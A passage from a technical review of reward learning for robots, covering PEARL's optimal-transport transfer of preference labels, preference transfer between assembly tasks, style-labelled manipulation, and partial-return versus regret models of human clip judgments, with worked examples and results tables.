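The first step matches source clips to target clips. Comparing them directly may be impossible, because the two tasks can describe their states differently. PEARL instead measures the distances between clips within each task and looks for a matching that preserves them. Clips that are close together in the source should correspond to clips that are close together in the target. If $T_{ij}$ is the share of the total weight that links source clip $x_i$ to target clip $y_j$, PEARL minimizes

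$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\big|d_s(x_i,x_{i'})-d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\big|^2\,T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'},$$

where $d_s$ and $d_t$ are the distances within the source and the target. Every clip in a task has the same total weight. This is a version of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost.

The second step carries the labels across. The label of a target pair is a weighted sum of the source labels $z$:

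$$z(y_j,y_{j'})=\sum_{i\neq i'}T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}\,z(x_i,x_{i'}).$$

PEARL rescales these sums to run from 0 to 1 and rounds them to one or the other.

The third step allows for mistakes in the new labels. As in Siththaranjan and colleagues' method for pooled judgments, the reward model predicts a normal distribution instead of a single score, here for each step of a clip. Training combines the loss on the means with the average loss on rewards drawn from the distributions, which gets less weight. A penalty stops the variances from shrinking to zero.

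### A matching example

Suppose a judge prefers source clip A to B and B to C. The distances are 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 3 between A and C. Among three target clips, the distances are 1 between P and Q, 2 between Q and R, and 3 between P and R. Matching A to P, B to Q and C to R preserves every distance, so the sum in the first step is zero. Matching A to R, B to Q and C to P instead leaves two distances mismatched, so the sum is higher. PEARL would therefore label P as better than Q and Q as better than R.

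In practice, PEARL solves a smoothed version of the problem, which can split a clip's weight between several matches. Suppose P is 80% matched to A and 20% to B, Q is 20% matched to A and 80% to B, and R is matched only to C. A label of 1 means the first clip is better.

| Target pair | Matching source pairs and their weights | Weighted label |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | A and B (0.64), label 1; B and A (0.04), label 0 | 0.64 |
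| P and R | A and C (0.80), label 1; B and C (0.20), label 1 | 1.00 |
| Q and R | A and C (0.20), label 1; B and C (0.80), label 1 | 1.00 |

The remaining 0.32 in the first row would compare a source clip with itself, so PEARL leaves it out. All three labels round to 1. The rounded labels no longer show that the first match was less certain, so the reward model has to learn which labels are doubtful.

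The example also shows how the labels could end up reversed. If B were exactly halfway between A and C, and Q exactly halfway between P and R, swapping the ends would also preserve every distance, so the distances alone would not determine which end was good. PEARL therefore needs good and bad clips to form different patterns, for instance because successful movements resemble one another more than random ones do.

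### What PEARL carried over

Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of source and target tasks. On average, 74.9% of the transferred labels matched the labels a program calculated from the true rewards. Robots trained on the transferred labels succeeded in 78.1% of attempts, compared with 83.8% for robots trained on the program's labels. Without the third step, the success rate was 71.2%. The table shows the percentages for the eight Meta-World combinations.

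| Target task | Label accuracy, source: pressing a button | Label accuracy, source: closing a tap | Success, source: pressing a button | Success, source: closing a tap | Success with the program's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 87.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| Closing a door | 78.0 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 86.4 | 94.8 |
| Opening a drawer | 76.6 | 77.0 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 96.6 |
| Sweeping a ball into a hole | 69.5 | 68.4 | 80.0 | 75.2 | 86.0 |

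Changing the source task changed label accuracy by at most 6 points, while changing the target task changed it by up to 19. The labels may therefore contain little information specific to the source task. In these tests, the source was only four clips, two from a competent robot and two from one moving at random. Such clips can show little more than that competent movement is better than random movement.

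In the Meta-World tests, PEARL relied on earlier training on the target task, although Liu and colleagues call the method zero-shot. The target clips came from robots that PEBBLE had been training on that same task with 2,000 to 8,000 of the program's labels. A developer starting on a new task would not have such clips. PEARL also requires both tasks to have the same set of possible actions, and it did worse when the tasks were very different, as in the researchers' tests with simulated walking robots.

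### From a short assembly task to a model aeroplane

Neither of these studies used people's judgments of the source tasks. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) studied whether people's own preferences carry over. They asked 19 graduate students to plan and carry out two assembly tasks, doing the actions in the order they preferred. The short task had 6 actions and took about four minutes, and the other, a model aeroplane, had 17 actions and took about nine. The aim was to predict each student's next action so that a robot could fetch the right part or tool in advance.

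The researchers learned each student's preferences from the order of the actions instead of from comparisons. They described the actions in both tasks with the same six features. Two recorded whether an action used the same part or the same tool as the previous one. The other four recorded how much physical and mental effort the action took and whether it came early or late. Students rated the effort themselves. The reward was a weighted sum of the features, $R(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$. The researchers estimated each student's weights $w$ from the short task and used them unchanged on the aeroplane task.

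This predicted 86.6% of the students' actions on the aeroplane. Choosing at random among the actions possible at each point predicted 54.3%, and the same features with random weights predicted 82.8%, so most of the accuracy came from the features and the constraints of the task. The students' own weights added 3.8 points, or about two-thirds of an action per aeroplane. Using one student's weights to predict another's actions would have been a better test of whether individual preferences carry over, but Nemlekar and colleagues did not do this.

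Some of the errors show why transfer failed. One student liked to leave physically hard work until the end. In the short task, that student's last actions also took more mental effort, which became a shortcut feature. The method learned to postpone both kinds of effort and made wrong predictions on the aeroplane. Another student left the propeller hub until the end, apparently because the propellers might break. The features from the short task didn't include fragility, so more demonstrations of that task could not have revealed this preference.

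### Recognizing named styles

A developer can avoid some of these problems by naming the preferences in advance. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied choices such as grasping an object low or high, or passing close to an obstacle or well away from it. Neither option is better in general, so the user states which one they want.

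The researchers first train a model on style-labeled demonstrations of source tasks. It learns both to carry out an instruction in a given style and to recognize the style of a demonstration. For a new task, the developer collects demonstrations without style labels, and a frozen copy of the recognizer labels them. The robot's policy then trains on these demonstrations, with the labels added to the instructions.

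In simulation, the recognizer labelled 96.4% of the target demonstrations correctly across five kinds of style, where guessing would give 50%. The trained robot followed the requested style in 83.8% of attempts, compared with 59.4% for a robot trained on the target demonstrations without style labels. The two robots completed the task almost equally often. On a real arm, the method transferred styles from moving objects around an obstacle to pushing a bowl, and from air hockey to billiards. The robot followed the requested style in 37 of 40 trials, compared with 21 without the labels.

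Further tests on two kinds of style show what the labels contributed. Every version in this table started from the same source-trained model. All figures are percentages.

| Training on the target task | Task completed, placement | Task completed, grasp height | Style followed, placement | Style followed, grasp height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 85 | 80 | 88 |
| 100 demonstrations, no style labels | 69 | 95 | 52 | 50 |
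| 100 demonstrations, recognizer's labels | 86 | 95 | 83 | 90 |
| 10 demonstrations, correct labels | 81 | 91 | 75 | 86 |
| 100 demonstrations, correct labels | 84 | 98 | 98 | 96 |

The source-trained robot could already follow the styles on the new tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning destroyed that ability, but using the recognizer's labels preserved it. Ten correctly labelled demonstrations worked almost as well, so a developer willing to label a few examples may not need the recognizer.

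The method works only with a fixed list of styles, and the target demonstrations have to include all of them. A user who wants the robot to grasp an object in the middle, for example, has no command for it. The labels also don't record which of two clips is better, so Hong and colleagues avoid the question of what people favor when they compare clips.

### Two models of how people judge clips

Most methods that learn from clips assume that people add up the reward in each clip. This sum is the clip's partial return. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the chance that a judge prefers clip $a$ to clip $b$ is

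$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in a}r_t-\sum_{t\in b}r_t\Big).$$

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge clips differently. In one example, a robot loses a point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. Most people would probably prefer the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

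The researchers propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward the robot can expect from state $s$ onwards. Let $Q^*(s,u)$ be the total it can expect if it first takes action $u$ and then acts as well as possible. The difference,

$$A^*(s,u)=Q^*(s,u)-V^*(s),$$

is the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the regret model is

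$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t\in a}A^*(s_t,u_t)-\sum_{t\in b}A^*(s_t,u_t)\Big).$$

In the example, the clip that approaches the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to return. The model predicts that people would choose the first clip 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues collected human judgments in a simple delivery game on a grid, and the regret model predicted them better than the partial-return model did. But the regret model assumes that people can recognize good behaviour, which they are less likely to do in an unfamiliar task. It also ignores luck, so it treats buying a lottery ticket as a mistake even if the ticket wins, while the partial-return model rates a clip of the winning purchase as excellent.

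### Why the scores may not hold elsewhere

Both formulas compare two sums, so the same software can fit either one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that when people judge by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the "reward" that training produces is an estimate of the optimal advantage.

This does little harm on the source task. In every state, at least one action has an advantage of zero, and none has a higher advantage. The highest possible total is therefore zero, and the robot can reach it only by taking a best action at every step. The researchers proved that an exact estimate gives the same best policies as the true reward.

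The proof doesn't extend to a task with different physics, because the advantages depend on where each action led in the source task. Suppose a robot loses a point per step and can take a left corridor of three steps or a right corridor of five. Going left is best, so every step along that route has an advantage of 0, while turning right has an advantage of −2. In the target task, the left corridor is slippery and each step succeeds a third of the time, so the route takes nine steps on average.

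| Route | True reward, source | True reward, target | Total of the learned scores, source and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −3 | −9 | 0 |
| Right | −5 | −5 | −2 |

The robot would learn to go right in the target task if it were trained with the true reward, but with the learned scores it would keep going left however long it practised, because those scores are still zero for every attempted step on the right-hand route.

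Fitting the regret model instead doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will transfer. The 2022 paper proved that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model recovers a reward with the same best policies as the true one, but only for the task in which people made the comparisons. A true reward of −1 per step and the learned scores in the table have identical advantages in the source task, so the regret model predicts the same choices for both, and no number of comparisons from that task can separate them. Comparisons from the slippery corridor could separate them, because under the true reward the model predicts that judges would now favour turning right.

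The tests of few-shot learning and PEARL were unlikely to reveal this problem, because in both a program labelled the source clips by adding up true rewards, as the partial-return model assumes. The problem also matters less for chatbots when developers treat each response as a separate choice, because in robot tasks it comes from adding up scores over many steps.

Estimation errors can cause problems even within one task. As with scores for text, adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change which of two equally long clips scores higher, but it can change what the robot does. If walking in a circle has a total score above zero, the robot can get a higher total by circling forever than by finishing. Knox and colleagues compared two uses of the learned scores in 1,080 tests on small grids. One treated the scores as rewards to add up, and the other took the highest-scoring action at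 each step. The results differed in 75 tests, and in 73 of those the score of the best loop correctly predicted which use would do better. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, reduced the problem.

### Training people to judge differently

Developers could also try to get the source judges to compare clips by partial return, which would bring the fitted scores closer to a true reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people trained to judge this way in one domain would do the same in another.

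Participants first learned the delivery game, in which a vehicle collects coins and has to avoid sheep. One group learned to calculate partial return, another learned to calculate regret, and a control group learned neither. All three groups then learned a new game with different rewards, in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth. Each group had ten people, and each person judged 50 pairs of clips from the new game.

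Training in partial return carried over to the new game. The partial-return model predicted the trained group's choices there significantly better than the control group's. But the statistical test compared individual judgments, and each group had only ten people, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

Training participants to use regret produced no such change, although it had worked when they judged clips from the game they trained on. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game was too tiring, and participants in that group reported more trouble focusing. There was also less room for improvement, because the regret model fitted the control group's choices better than the partial-return model fitted the choices of people trained to use partial return.

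The researchers then learned rewards from each group's judgments of the spaceship game. Rewards from both trained groups led to near-optimal play more often than those from the control group. But they tested these rewards in the same game people had judged, so the experiment shows that a way of judging can carry over to a new task but doesn't show whether a learned reward can.

The wording of the question can also affect the judgments. In a separate experiment with the delivery game, people's choices shifted slightly towards partial return when they were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which path they preferred. A developer who reuses a set of clip comparisons therefore needs to know what the judges had learned beforehand and what question they answered.
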